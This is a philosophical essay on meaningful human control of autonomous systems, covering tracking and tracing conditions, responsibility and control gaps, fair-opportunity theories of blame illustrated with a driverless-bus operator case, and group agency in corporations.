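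Veluwenkamp bases his argument on the theories of individual responsibility from which tracking gets part of its appeal. A drug addict with irresistible desires wants a high, believes that the drug will give her one, and takes it. She responds perfectly to her motivating reasons, so if control meant responding to those, she would be in full control. But she can't respond to her normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life she would have. So when Fischer and Ravizza say that a responsible person must be able to respond to reasons, they have to mean normative reasons. If tracking is their requirement applied to systems, it must concern normative reasons as well. Like motivating reasons, these may be proximal or distal, so Veluwenkamp keeps the proximity scale but puts normative reasons on it instead of motivating ones.

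This seems right about the system as a whole, but it doesn't follow that every device in it should respond to normative reasons. A steering wheel follows the driver's intentions, and nobody wants it to assess them. If the driver sees a child in the road and turns the wheel, she and the car together have responded to the child. A machine needs to respond to more than someone's intentions only when nobody else in the system will, as happened at Williston.

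Engineers also can't measure normative reasons the way they measure pressure on a steering wheel, so they have to rely on somebody's judgement about which facts count, and that judgement is a mental state too. In practice, then, Veluwenkamp's distinction mostly changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a company's managers believe that cars needn't brake for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings, and the company programs its cars accordingly. The cars track the managers' motivating reasons perfectly. On Veluwenkamp's reading they still fail, because a person in the road is a reason to brake whatever the managers believe.

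### Can tracking tell us whom to blame?

Veluwenkamp argues that if tracking concerns normative reasons, then on many views of morality it can't help us work out who is responsible. His argument depends on a distinction Thomas Nagel introduced between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. A woman may have a reason to visit someone because that person is her mother. This reason is agent-relative, since a stranger doesn't share it. That a visit would make a lonely person happy is an agent-neutral reason, which she and the stranger both have. Classical utilitarians, who think that we ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

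The argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play an important role in assigning responsibility.

Veluwenkamp concludes that meaningful human control, as its defenders present it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. Premises 2 and 3 are enough for this conclusion. Premise 1 explains why it matters, since the incompatibility would not be a problem for an account that assigned no responsibility.

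Veluwenkamp defends premise 1 by appealing to Sparrow, who held that someone must be answerable for each death in a just war. He finds two worries here, one about whether the right person is responsible at all and one about whether we can know who that person is. He imagines a definition on which a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That aim may be noble, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the definition would not help us find out who was responsible.

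The example is a good objection to a definition that doesn't mention people, but a weaker reason to expect a theory of control to identify the culprit. Even when the law defines a hit-and-run offence precisely, the police need witnesses and cameras to find the driver. So premise 1 is plausible if it means that the account should explain what makes someone responsible, but doubtful if it means that the account should make that person easy to identify. Veluwenkamp later separated the two worries more sharply. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

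For premise 2 he can quote the defenders of tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it, and according to the paper on truck convoys, drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds fully to their intentions. Veluwenkamp finds the idea attractive because it would connect a person with an outcome without any direct causal link. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original definition doesn't commit them to it. They allow a system to track the reasons of lawmakers, as a car does when it keeps to the speed limit, but nobody infers that the legislature is to blame when the car hits a wall.

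Premise 3 is the most interesting. Suppose a child runs in front of an automated car. The child's safety is a reason for the car to stop. If that reason is agent-neutral, it is a reason for the driver, the designer and everyone else. The car may respond to it, but we can't then ask whose reason the car responded to, because it doesn't belong to anyone in particular. This difficulty doesn't depend on utilitarianism, since hardly any moral theory would make a child's safety a reason for the driver alone.

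One might reply that the driver and the designer can do different things about the child. The driver can brake, and the designer could have improved the sensors a year earlier. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances, and their circumstances differ. Even a utilitarian can therefore talk about the driver's reasons, meaning those that bear on what the driver can do. Veluwenkamp could answer that tracking is about what the car should do, and that only one set of reasons bears on that. I think this answer succeeds, but it shows that the trouble arises because the tracking condition applies to the behaviour of a whole system, whereas Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with what one person decides.

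A further problem is that tracking could matter to responsibility without identifying who is responsible. If a car's brakes fail, that helps to excuse the driver, even if we don't know who damaged them. A failure of tracking might help to excuse her in the same way, by showing that the system gave her too little control. Veluwenkamp shows at most that tracking can't identify the responsible person when the reasons are everyone's, not that it has no important role.

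He sees three options for defenders of meaningful human control. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would put them at odds with the many moral theories, and the many people who aren't philosophers, that accept some form of consequentialism. They could let systems track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer appeal to theories of individual responsibility and would have to "seek legitimacy elsewhere". He prefers the third option, giving up premise 2. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

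On this view, tracing has to assign responsibility by itself, so it will need a requirement about what each person had the power to do. Suppose an engineer knows that her company's car can't detect crossing trucks and that people may hold her responsible for the results. She warns her managers, and they overrule her. She has all the understanding that the tracing condition requires, but she lacks the power to change the car, and most of us would blame the managers.

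### The commander and the unlawful weapon

The commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is a good test of Veluwenkamp's proposal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that her weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it serves her aim of gaining a military advantage, so they must mean her motivating reasons.

On a normative reading, the verdict looks different. Suppose the attack is unlawful because civilians are nearby. Their presence counts heavily against attacking, but the weapon would behave the same way if they were absent. One could say that it responds to one genuine reason, since military advantage counts for something. But it misses the reasons that matter most, so it tracks normative reasons badly, if at all.

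If tracking were necessary for anyone to be responsible, the commander could excuse herself by saying her weapon was crude, which would be a serious problem for the theory. Veluwenkamp's preferred option avoids this result. The weapon fails the tracking condition, so nobody should have used it. The commander is culpable because she understood what it would do and that others would hold her responsible. The case is probably the best evidence for separating the two conditions.

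But Fischer and Ravizza can blame the commander without any such separation, just as they can blame a clear-headed murderer. She could have taken the civilians into account before the launch, when she was part of the system. So the system could respond to normative reasons while she was deciding, but not after the launch. Whether tracking fails seems to depend on which of these moments we consider, and the 2018 definition doesn't specify which.

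### Control gaps in place of responsibility gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and argue that there are no responsibility gaps. When an autonomous machine harms someone, they say, either no one is to blame, as in an ordinary accident, or people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They argue that the real problem is that some machines are too dangerous to use.

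Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no one can blame any human being for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But a reason to do something exists only if doing it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

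This is a neat argument against their own definition, but I doubt it answers Sparrow's worry. Suppose a hospital ought always to have someone on duty who answers for its morphine, and one night the post is empty. The requirement still makes sense when it isn't met, and the empty post would be a good reason to keep the morphine locked up. Sparrow thinks someone ought to be answerable for each death in war, and that with autonomous weapons no one would be. He doesn't have to claim that blame is already fitting even though there is no one to blame.

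Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. People may expect a machine's act to call for as much blame as the same act by a human. Sparrow, for instance, points out that a human being who did what his imaginary aircraft did would immediately face a war-crimes charge. But a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and when a young child breaks a window we don't conclude that some blame is missing. The comparison is helpful, though it might not satisfy a grieving family. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that much of this debate repeats an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment.

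Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose control gaps in place of responsibility gaps. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had used this term for cases in which people have too little control over a system, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply it to the machine itself. A machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons.

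Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain how much control is enough by comparing two drivers who have accidents. One is drunk, and the other is sober and careful but has the sun in her eyes. The drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The sober driver doesn't, however bad her accident is, because we accept the risk she poses. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent, and it may well be lower for machines than for people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore reject the suggestion that a machine is good enough as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than a person.

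They think there is a duty to close control gaps, and that for machines it falls on the people who design, build and regulate them. These people can still deserve blame, but mainly for building or approving something too risky. If they neglect the duty, they are directly to blame for the gap, even if nothing ever goes wrong, and indirectly to blame for any accident that results. On this account, a car whose automatic steering can be used on roads for which its makers know it is unsuited has a control gap every time someone drives it there, whether or not it crashes.

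Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap. Two raise the machine's control, either by making it a genuine moral agent or by enabling human operators to understand it and step in, which they take to be meaningful human control. The other two reduce how much control the machine needs. Engineers can add safety barriers, and regulators can restrict where the machine operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

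Meaningful human control has become one tool among four, which may demote it too far. If a machine has a control gap exactly when it poses an unacceptable risk, then the train that nobody understands has no control gap as long as it is safe enough. Many people would still want somebody to be in charge of it. They may be wrong to want this, but a theory that measures control by risk doesn't account for it.

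### Four properties for engineers

The AiTech group at TU Delft took up the practical side of the idea. In the paper that warned that a controlled system can still produce unacceptable results, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, set out four properties that engineers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
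2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, such as their pictures of the task and of each other.
3. The responsibility that a person bears is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and what people do who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends an idea from car engineering. Makers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the automation can work, such as certain types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a moral version that also covers what the system ought and ought not to do. Their analogy is a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought to be used for nails.

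One of their two test cases is a hiring system. Job candidates record answers to set questions, and software scores their faces, words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees and on their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go through. Neither the employer nor the candidates receive any explanation of the scores. The employer hopes, among other things, to make the workforce more diverse.

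The software can score anyone with a camera, but it probably shouldn't score a candidate whose facial paralysis affects her expressions. Under the first of the four properties, the employer would have to settle this in advance. Managers may believe that a score measures creativity when it really measures resemblance to employees who got good reviews. The second property rules out this kind of mismatch, which would be serious if the aim is diversity. Under the third, a recruiter who can neither see how the scores come about nor change the list shouldn't have to answer for the list. Under the fourth, whoever sets the pass mark should know that the rejections are partly their own doing.

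The third property turns an old principle about blame into an instruction for design. If people deserve blame only for what they can control, we can treat the recruiter fairly either by blaming her less or by giving her more control. The second view has an advantage here, because a design standard can require giving her more control, whereas a theory of excuses supports only blaming her less. But engineers who follow the property still have to know what kind of control makes blame fair, which is the question Fischer and Ravizza set out to answer.

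### What happens to the borrowed support

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory because they wanted the kind of control that keeps people responsible. If tracking has nothing to do with who is responsible, designers could fairly ask why they should aim for it instead of simply aiming for reliability or safety.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because it inherits its plausibility from theories of individual responsibility, and the case of the drug addict works only if we grant this. He then recommends that tracking stop playing an important role in assigning responsibility. But if it does, it is unclear why the drug addict should still matter. He warned that anyone who chose motivating reasons would have to look for support elsewhere, and the same seems true of the option he prefers.

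He could answer that normative reasons don't need support from elsewhere, because a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, and a system should respond to such facts. This is true, but it has little to do with human control, since a car should stop for a child whether or not any person controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insisted that the reasons be human ones. If tracking now means responding to whatever really counts in favour of an action, a system that tracks perfectly does what it should, and the word "human" adds nothing.

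A more modest version of the second view keeps the connection between tracking and blame. Designers can treat tracking as a standard because people can't fairly answer for a system that leaves them no chance to act on good reasons. A low tracking score wouldn't automatically excuse anyone, since the commander chose her weapon knowing how badly it would do. But it would count in favour of a driver or a recruiter who had to use a system they had no say in designing.

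## Third view: only persons respond to reasons, and systems give or deny them the chance

On the third view, only people respond to reasons, and a machine matters to blame because it can give a person a fair chance to respond or take that chance away. Suppose a recruiter has to use scoring software that she can neither understand nor change. She can still think as well as ever, so if we excuse her, we do so because she had nothing useful to think about. The philosophers who developed this view wrote about people, not automated machines, so its implications for operators and software are inferences from their work.

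### Why the agent and not the mechanism

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to play the guitar instead, Zappa would gladly switch, which suggests that he is playing the banjo freely. Suppose that Jerry Garcia, like the neurosurgeon in the treasurer's case, is secretly ready to make Zappa keep playing the banjo but never needs to intervene. Zappa would then keep playing it even if Hendrix asked him to switch, so Zappa himself no longer seems to respond to that reason.

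This is why Fischer sets Garcia aside and tests the mechanism rather than the agent. Michael McKenna defends a theory about agents instead in "Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms" (2013). Brink and Nelkin agree with him in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), because they think that excuses depend on the agent's capacities rather than those of her mechanisms.

Suppose a man flies into a rage and smashes a colleague's phone. Once the rage has started, it may not respond to any reason. But he knows how to calm himself down and often does, and most of us would blame him for not doing so this time. On Fischer's theory, he seems to be excused if the mechanism is the rage. He is to blame if the mechanism is his whole capacity for self-control, but then "mechanism" is nearly another word for the man. Unlike someone who defends a theory about agents, Fischer needs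 some way to decide which mechanism is the relevant one, and this gets harder when machines are involved.

This view has to explain how Zappa can respond to reasons while Garcia is waiting. McKenna agrees with Fischer that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events, so he doesn't need to show that Zappa had a real alternative. The natural solution is to apply Fischer's test to the whole person. We imagine Zappa as he is, but without Garcia, and ask whether he would put the banjo down for Hendrix. Garcia's plan is about what Garcia would do to Zappa, so it doesn't reduce Zappa's own abilities as long as Garcia doesn't intervene.

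Brink and Nelkin make a stronger claim than McKenna needs. They hold that a wrongdoer is to blame only if she was able to do otherwise, and that people in Frankfurt's cases were able to. In their sense, a person is able to do otherwise if she has the general capacities and opportunities and nothing actually impairs them at the time. The treasurer who stole from the charity meets this condition, because the neurosurgeon's device never activated. They admit that in another sense she could not have done otherwise, but they deny that blame depends on that sense. Fischer could reply that the ability they describe is just guidance control under a different name.

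Both sides blame the treasurer, so her case doesn't settle whether the theory should be about agents or mechanisms. The choice matters more when part of what produces an action lies outside the person. A drone is arguably part of the mechanism behind an officer's attack, but it clearly isn't part of the officer.

### Competence and opportunity

Brink and Nelkin take the outline of their theory from criminal law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that we should punish people only if they had the normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to exercise them. Brink and Nelkin call the capacities normative competence and the opportunity situational control. Competence is the ability to recognise wrongdoing and to act on that recognition, which roughly matches receptivity and reactivity. To be blameworthy, a person must have these abilities but needn't have used them, since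 otherwise we could never blame someone who knew better and did wrong anyway.

Brink and Nelkin are stricter than Fischer and Ravizza about the ability to act on reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that someone who can act on one strong reason can act on any. Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobe makes this hard to believe. The man stays at home even on the day of his daughter's wedding, but he would leave if the house were on fire. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, he could have gone to the wedding because he would leave in a fire. Brink and Nelkin would excuse him, at least in part. They also ask why Fischer and Ravizza don't treat recognising reasons the same way, so that someone who can recognise one reason can recognise any. They suggest judging a frightened person's self-control by how she would act in the face of comparable fears.

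Brink and Nelkin think recent philosophers have neglected situational control. Their main example is duress, as when criminals threaten to hurt someone's family unless she drives the getaway car. Her capacities are intact, but she has no fair chance to do the right thing. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, excuses such a person if someone "of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist, provided she wasn't responsible for getting into the situation. The obstacle can also be impersonal. Aristotle described a captain who throws valuable cargo overboard in a storm, and Brink and Nelkin mention lighting so poor that a passer-by can't see someone in need.

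They bring competence and situational control under one principle, that people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. They think this also explains why it is unfair to punish people under a law passed after the event, or for breaking a law they did everything in their power to obey. If the principle is right, a poor display is probably best compared to poor lighting.

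### Four seconds at a console

Suppose Maria supervises driverless buses from a control room. One evening an alarm sounds, and she has four seconds to press "continue" or "stop". Her screen shows the bus's number and the word "obstruction", but no picture. Plastic bags cause most of these alarms, and an emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor. She presses "continue", and the bus hits a man lying in the road.

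Maria was sober and well trained, and she would have stopped the bus if she had seen the man. On Brink and Nelkin's account, she was competent but had no fair opportunity to stop, because the console left her unable to see the man, just as a broken street lamp would have. On the first view, the enlarged mechanism of operator, software and bus failed to respond to a man in the road, so Maria lacked control over what it did. Both accounts excuse her, and both allow us to ask whether other people are responsible, such as a manager who left out the camera picture to save money.

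In another version of the case, Maria has a clear picture and twenty seconds. She sees the man but presses "continue" because she wants to finish her shift on time. Brink and Nelkin can readily blame her, since she had both the competence and the chance to respond. The system-level account is harder to apply. Operator, software and bus together ran over a man they had every reason to avoid, so the account could seem to imply, absurdly, that the system failed to track the reasons and Maria therefore lacked control. A defender would answer that the system was able to respond to those reasons, even though it didn't. This is true, but the system had that ability only because Maria did.

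The accounts also give different verdicts if Maria again has four seconds and no picture, but the bus now has an automatic brake that reliably stops it for people, whichever button she presses. The system now responds to people in the road, and if its engineers understand it and know that they answer for it, it meets both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Maria still has no chance to do anything useful. If the brake failed, she would be as blameless as before, though the company might be tempted to point to her as the human in control. A court trying her should consider what opportunity she had, even though the system-level verdict should matter more to a passenger choosing between two bus companies.

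Brink and Nelkin give a reason to doubt that any single number of seconds is enough for everyone. They consider a version of their theory on which competence and situation interact, so that the same peer pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult. Similarly, four seconds might be enough for an operator who has dealt with hundreds of these alarms but too few for a new operator. If we extend their advice about frightened people, the right evidence about Maria would be how she does with other four-second alarms, not how well she answers questions in a classroom.

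Brink and Nelkin also think responsibility comes in degrees, because competence and opportunity do. They would like criminal courts to have a verdict of partial responsibility between guilty and not guilty. With eight seconds and a blurred picture, Maria might be partly to blame. A middling score from a method like Calvert's could then be some evidence of how much a driver is to blame.

The account has more trouble with ignorance that an act is wrong. Suppose Maria sees the man clearly and in time, and can generally tell right from wrong, but years of company training have convinced her that running over trespassers is acceptable. *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* (Husak 2025) argues that Brink's principle can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to blame. Brink and Nelkin could say that the training deprived her of a fair opportunity, but then they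 would need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't excuse everyone with a bad upbringing. Most of us would find Maria's belief monstrous and still blame her. We might be less sure if the company had taught her something subtler, for example that passengers' safety always comes before that of people outside the bus.

### Capacities that depend on surroundings

Brink and Nelkin's theory seems to require a boundary between what a person is able to do and what her situation allows. A defender of the system-level account can reply that there is no such boundary, because how well anyone responds to reasons depends on where they are and who is with them.

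Manuel Vargas makes the best case for this view in *Building Better Beings* (2013). Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility* that Vargas rejects the common assumptions that reasons-responsiveness is a fact about the person alone and that it is a single capacity. Noticing that someone is upset, recognising a right and working out one's duty may draw on different abilities, and surroundings can impair one of these without affecting the others. Vargas's evidence includes stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a stereotype about one's group causes stress and makes one perform worse. Psychologists have since disputed how large and reliable this effect is, but the general point that surroundings can make people worse at thinking doesn't depend on it. For example, it is harder to do arithmetic next to a ringing alarm.

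So Vargas thinks that someone can be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. In his view, praise and blame are justified because, as a practice, they help people become more sensitive to moral considerations. How responsive a person has to be in a given setting depends on which standard would best serve that aim. On this account Maria isn't blameworthy, because no amount of blame could teach operators to see a man whom their screens don't show. Brink and Nelkin would say that she was a responsible agent with an excuse, whereas Vargas could say that, at that console, she wasn't a responsible agent at all.

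Holroyd objects that this makes responsible agency too patchy. Situations often dull our sensitivity without our knowing it, so for all we know, we are often not responsible agents. In her example, Alfred is drawing up a shortlist for a job. Because of biases he isn't aware of, white men's CVs seem outstanding to him, and he shortlists only white men. Vargas concludes that people are not yet responsible for such choices, partly because too few of them know about the bias or how to counteract it, and partly because blame might make them hostile.

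Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2015) also think that responsiveness depends on other people, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson. They compare responsiveness to an immune system, which can fight the diseases it already recognises and learn to fight new ones. A person can likewise become sensitive to a reason she doesn't yet notice, often because she cares what others, whom McGeer and Pettit call her audience, will think of her conduct. When people hold her responsible, they urge her to use her capacity and to think about what she is doing, which can improve the capacity. As Holroyd develops this idea, Alfred may well be responsible, since he could have come to see the problem if colleagues had challenged him.

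Holroyd cites some evidence that holding people responsible helps. In one experiment, confronting people about bias reduced how much of it they later expressed. In another, blame didn't increase implicit bias or reduce it more than a neutral conversation did, but the people who were blamed expressed stronger intentions to change. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since people who have just been blamed have an obvious motive to promise improvement. Holroyd also notices a difficulty in the theory. Some people only ever face an uncritical audience, so McGeer and Pettit have to decide whether a person's audience includes critics she could imagine but will probably never meet.

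An audience can't help Maria during the four seconds, but it may help her over several months. If operators meet every week to explain their near misses to each other, they may learn which alarms tend to be serious and start to demand better screens. If the company just blames whoever was on duty, operators learn only that the job is a bad one. McGeer and Pettit's idea therefore supports holding operators responsible when they have some means of improving, but it doesn't support blaming Maria for that evening.

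### A larger mechanism or a better opportunity?

Vargas, McGeer and Pettit show that a person's responsiveness to reasons can vary and depends partly on her surroundings. Critics of the extended mind point out that a person can depend on something without its becoming part of her. They would therefore deny that this dependence supports the first view, which counts the console, the colleagues and the rules as parts of the mechanism that responds to reasons.

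McGeer and Pettit's theory in particular gives people the central place. McGeer later developed the idea in *Scaffolding Agency*, which treats such capacities as a kind of skill. According to *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023), she requires only that a responsible agent have "susceptibility to the scaffolding power of the reactive attitudes". That is, the agent must experience attitudes such as resentment as a moral appeal. Maria and her manager can feel the force of a reproach, but there is no point in reproaching the console. It may help determine what Maria can respond to, but no one could hold it responsible.

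Suppose that Maria's screen outlines in red anything that looks like a person, and that after two years she relies on the outlines as she relies on her glasses. If the outlining fails, it isn't obvious whether she has lost an opportunity or part of her ability to see. The difference matters a good deal for the first view, because what belongs to the mechanism determines what has to respond to reasons, but it matters very little for Brink and Nelkin, because either loss can deprive her of a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This seems a good reason to prefer a richer account of opportunity to a larger mechanism, at least when deciding whether to blame one person.

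Besides time, information and the absence of threats, a richer account would have to include whether Maria had practised on realistic alarms, whether anyone listened when she complained about the screen, and whether the company punished operators for stopping a bus unnecessarily. Designers could use these questions as readily as courts could, and they would have a reason to give people these chances that doesn't depend on treating the bus as part of anyone's mind.

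But the account judges people one at a time. Maria had four seconds. The engineer who designed the screen may have had no way of knowing how often the alarm would sound, and the manager who cut the camera picture may have relied on a report that the alarms were almost always false. If each of them was competent and none had a fair opportunity to prevent the man's death, the third view implies nobody is to blame, even if the company could easily have prevented it by combining what its staff knew.

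## Fourth view: some organised systems are agents with reasons of their own

On the fourth view, the bus company may be to blame for the man's death as an agent in its own right, even if Maria, the engineer and the manager all have good excuses. Its fault would be that it never combined what its staff knew.

Philosophers developed this view to deal with firms, courts and states. One of their standard examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. Christian List recounts in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that an inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy about safety, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List and his colleague Philip Pettit think the company itself should have been held responsible.

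List warns that we can't infer this just from the shortage of blame. He imagines crowds meeting unforeseeably in a town centre and causing a stampede in which people are hurt, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. Nobody is responsible, and it would be silly to blame "the pedestrians" as a body just so that someone is blamed. Defenders of the fourth view therefore need independent grounds for thinking that a ferry company, unlike a crowd, can respond to reasons.

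### How a board can decide what its members reject

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, base their case on a puzzle about voting, the discursive dilemma. Suppose Maria's company has three directors, who are deciding whether to put cameras on the buses. They all agree that the company should do so if and only if the danger is serious and the cameras would work. They then vote on each question:

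| | Is the danger serious? | Would cameras work? | Should we fit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three directors accept. By majority vote, the danger is serious and the cameras would work, but the company shouldn't fit them. Nobody has reasoned badly, and further discussion might not help, since the directors may go on disagreeing about the facts.

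The board could vote only on the last question and reject the cameras. But it would then have no reason for its decision, because Ben and Chloe oppose the cameras on different grounds and neither ground has a majority. Or it could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows from the answers. It would then fit the cameras for reasons it could state, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

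In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), List adds a third condition, that the firm be able to afford the device. If Ana now thinks that the cameras cost too much, while Ben and Chloe think that the company can afford them, each of the three conditions still passes by two votes to one, and the board is committed to buying the cameras even though every director thinks it shouldn't.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a board wants a procedure that can handle any consistent opinions its members might have, gives each member equal weight, and settles each question only by the members' answers to it, using the same method for every question. For questions connected like these, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers. The board could get consistency by letting Ana decide everything, but its judgements would then just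 be Ana's.

An agent can't reliably pursue a goal if its judgements contradict each other. So to act as one agent without a dictator, a group usually has to let its answers to some questions depend on its answers to others. List and Pettit therefore conclude that such a group must sometimes form judgements that most or even all of its members reject.

This shows that a group's judgement needn't be a summary of its members' judgements on the same question, but not that the group is an agent, since a spreadsheet could work out the board's decision from the votes. To argue that groups are agents, List relies on how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists treat firms as agents that pursue profit, and some theorists of international relations treat states as rational players in a game. He argues that if we can't explain what these bodies do without treating them as agents, we are provisionally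 justified in believing that they are agents, just as physicists are justified in believing in electromagnetic fields.

Lars Moen objects that we can't properly explain strategic behaviour in a group without looking at its members. In the original vote, for example, Ben can see that the cameras will pass if the board votes only on the first two questions. So he votes that the danger isn't serious, which he doesn't believe, and the cameras are rejected. The company's official reason, as recorded in the minutes, is now one that only Chloe sincerely accepts. List replies that we may have to look at the members for some purposes but can still treat the group as an agent for others. That is fair, but the example is still awkward for anyone who wants to blame a company for its reasons, because the official reasons may have little to do with why the company acted.

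### Corporations with mechanisms of their own

Companies do most things without a vote, and Hess's (2014) *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)* offers a theory that covers these less formal decisions too. Hess answers the objection that corporations can't be free because outside forces control them. She argues that some corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own, and that when they do, they act freely and are morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the same idea of reasons-responsiveness from Fischer and Ravizza four years later.

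In her account, a corporation has commitments, roughly beliefs and desires, which together make up its "rational point of view". These can come from explicit decisions, the company's culture, or what she calls distributed decision-making. For example, when a company plans a new product, one department might change the plan for tax reasons, another to protect the company's image, and a third to keep a supplier happy. The final product reflects all these concerns, though nobody weighed them together. Hess says that earlier theories, including List and Pettit's, don't allow for such decisions, although modern companies couldn't work without them. Employees needn't know that they are carrying out the company's commitments, as long as they wouldn't have acted as they did without those commitments.

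Hess imagines a corporation, ACME, whose new practices are damaging the environment. If an employee notices the damage but does nothing, ACME has not discovered it. If she changes what she and her colleagues do, guided at least partly by ACME's existing commitments, ACME has begun to respond. Hess thinks ACME could also respond without anyone intending it to. Records of the damage could build up, costs could appear in different places, and various employees could adjust their own work until ACME returned to its good habits.

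The last case is the most doubtful. If employees noticed only financial costs, ACME might have kept poisoning a river where killing the fish cost it nothing. It would then have been responding to the expense rather than the damage, but Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise some moral reasons. Hess could answer that a company with real environmental commitments would make its staff take harm to the fish into account. So whether ACME is a moral agent seems to depend on what its records and routines lead its staff to notice.

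Hess's account also has a counterpart to ownership. If outsiders force a belief on a corporation against its existing commitments, she says, the belief isn't the corporation's own, just as a belief produced by hypnosis isn't a person's own. She doesn't think ordinary changes of management are like this, because new chief executives change companies gradually and have to negotiate with the commitments and structures already there.

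*Do group agents have free will?* adds a test of whether the group itself controls what it does. Suppose a company intends to open a depot and opens it. Without that intention, it wouldn't have opened the depot. With it, the company would have gone ahead even if a few managers had held different opinions. List therefore argues that in typical cases the company's intention makes the difference, rather than the precise mix of individual opinions. He also argues that group agents have genuine alternatives, which Fischer would consider unnecessary. But List warns that free will isn't enough for responsibility. Chimpanzees may have a basic form of it, but we don't blame them because they can't judge what is right and wrong.

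Some philosophers, including Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna, doubt that corporations can meet any serious standard of this kind. Hess replies that most of the difficulties they raise affect only older theories of groups. Another common objection is that a company can't feel guilty. Björnsson and Hess answer that a company can have states that play the role of guilt, such as accepting that it did wrong and being disposed to make amends. This won't satisfy people who think guilt has to be painful, or Sparrow, who thinks only something capable of suffering can be punished.

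### The system as culprit and the system as instrument

Hess asks whether a corporation responds to reasons in order to determine whether it is responsible, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 theory is meant to determine whether human beings still have enough control over a reasons-responsive system to be responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp makes this second purpose part of his definition of meaningful human control. In the 2018 theory, the drone, its crew and its rules of engagement may respond to reasons together, but the combination is never to blame. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company can control a system, but only a human being can meet the tracing condition.

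The theories also differ about whose reasons matter, since Hess's concerns the corporation's own reasons and the tracking condition concerns human ones. When the three directors commit the company to cameras that none of them wants, the company's behaviour follows from its own judgements about danger, effectiveness and cost. It isn't clear that it follows any human being's reasons, because every director rejects the decision even though a majority supports each premise. One could say the directors are in control because the decision tracks their prior agreement to be bound by their answers. This is plausible for a board that can see the result and reconsider, but less so for a distributed decision that nobody knows the company has made.

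So making a system more of an agent could weaken human control over it. A well-organised company can keep to its commitments despite changes of staff and the private doubts of its employees. This stability is part of Hess's case for blaming the company, but it also makes those commitments harder for an employee to change. A company that can discuss its commitments but resists changing them may be enough if we mainly want someone to blame, but it may not be if we want people to be in charge.

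### Groups with machines in them

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures as the "hardware" instead of electronics. He sets three conditions for holding any agent responsible, none of which rules out a company or a machine. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control what it chooses.

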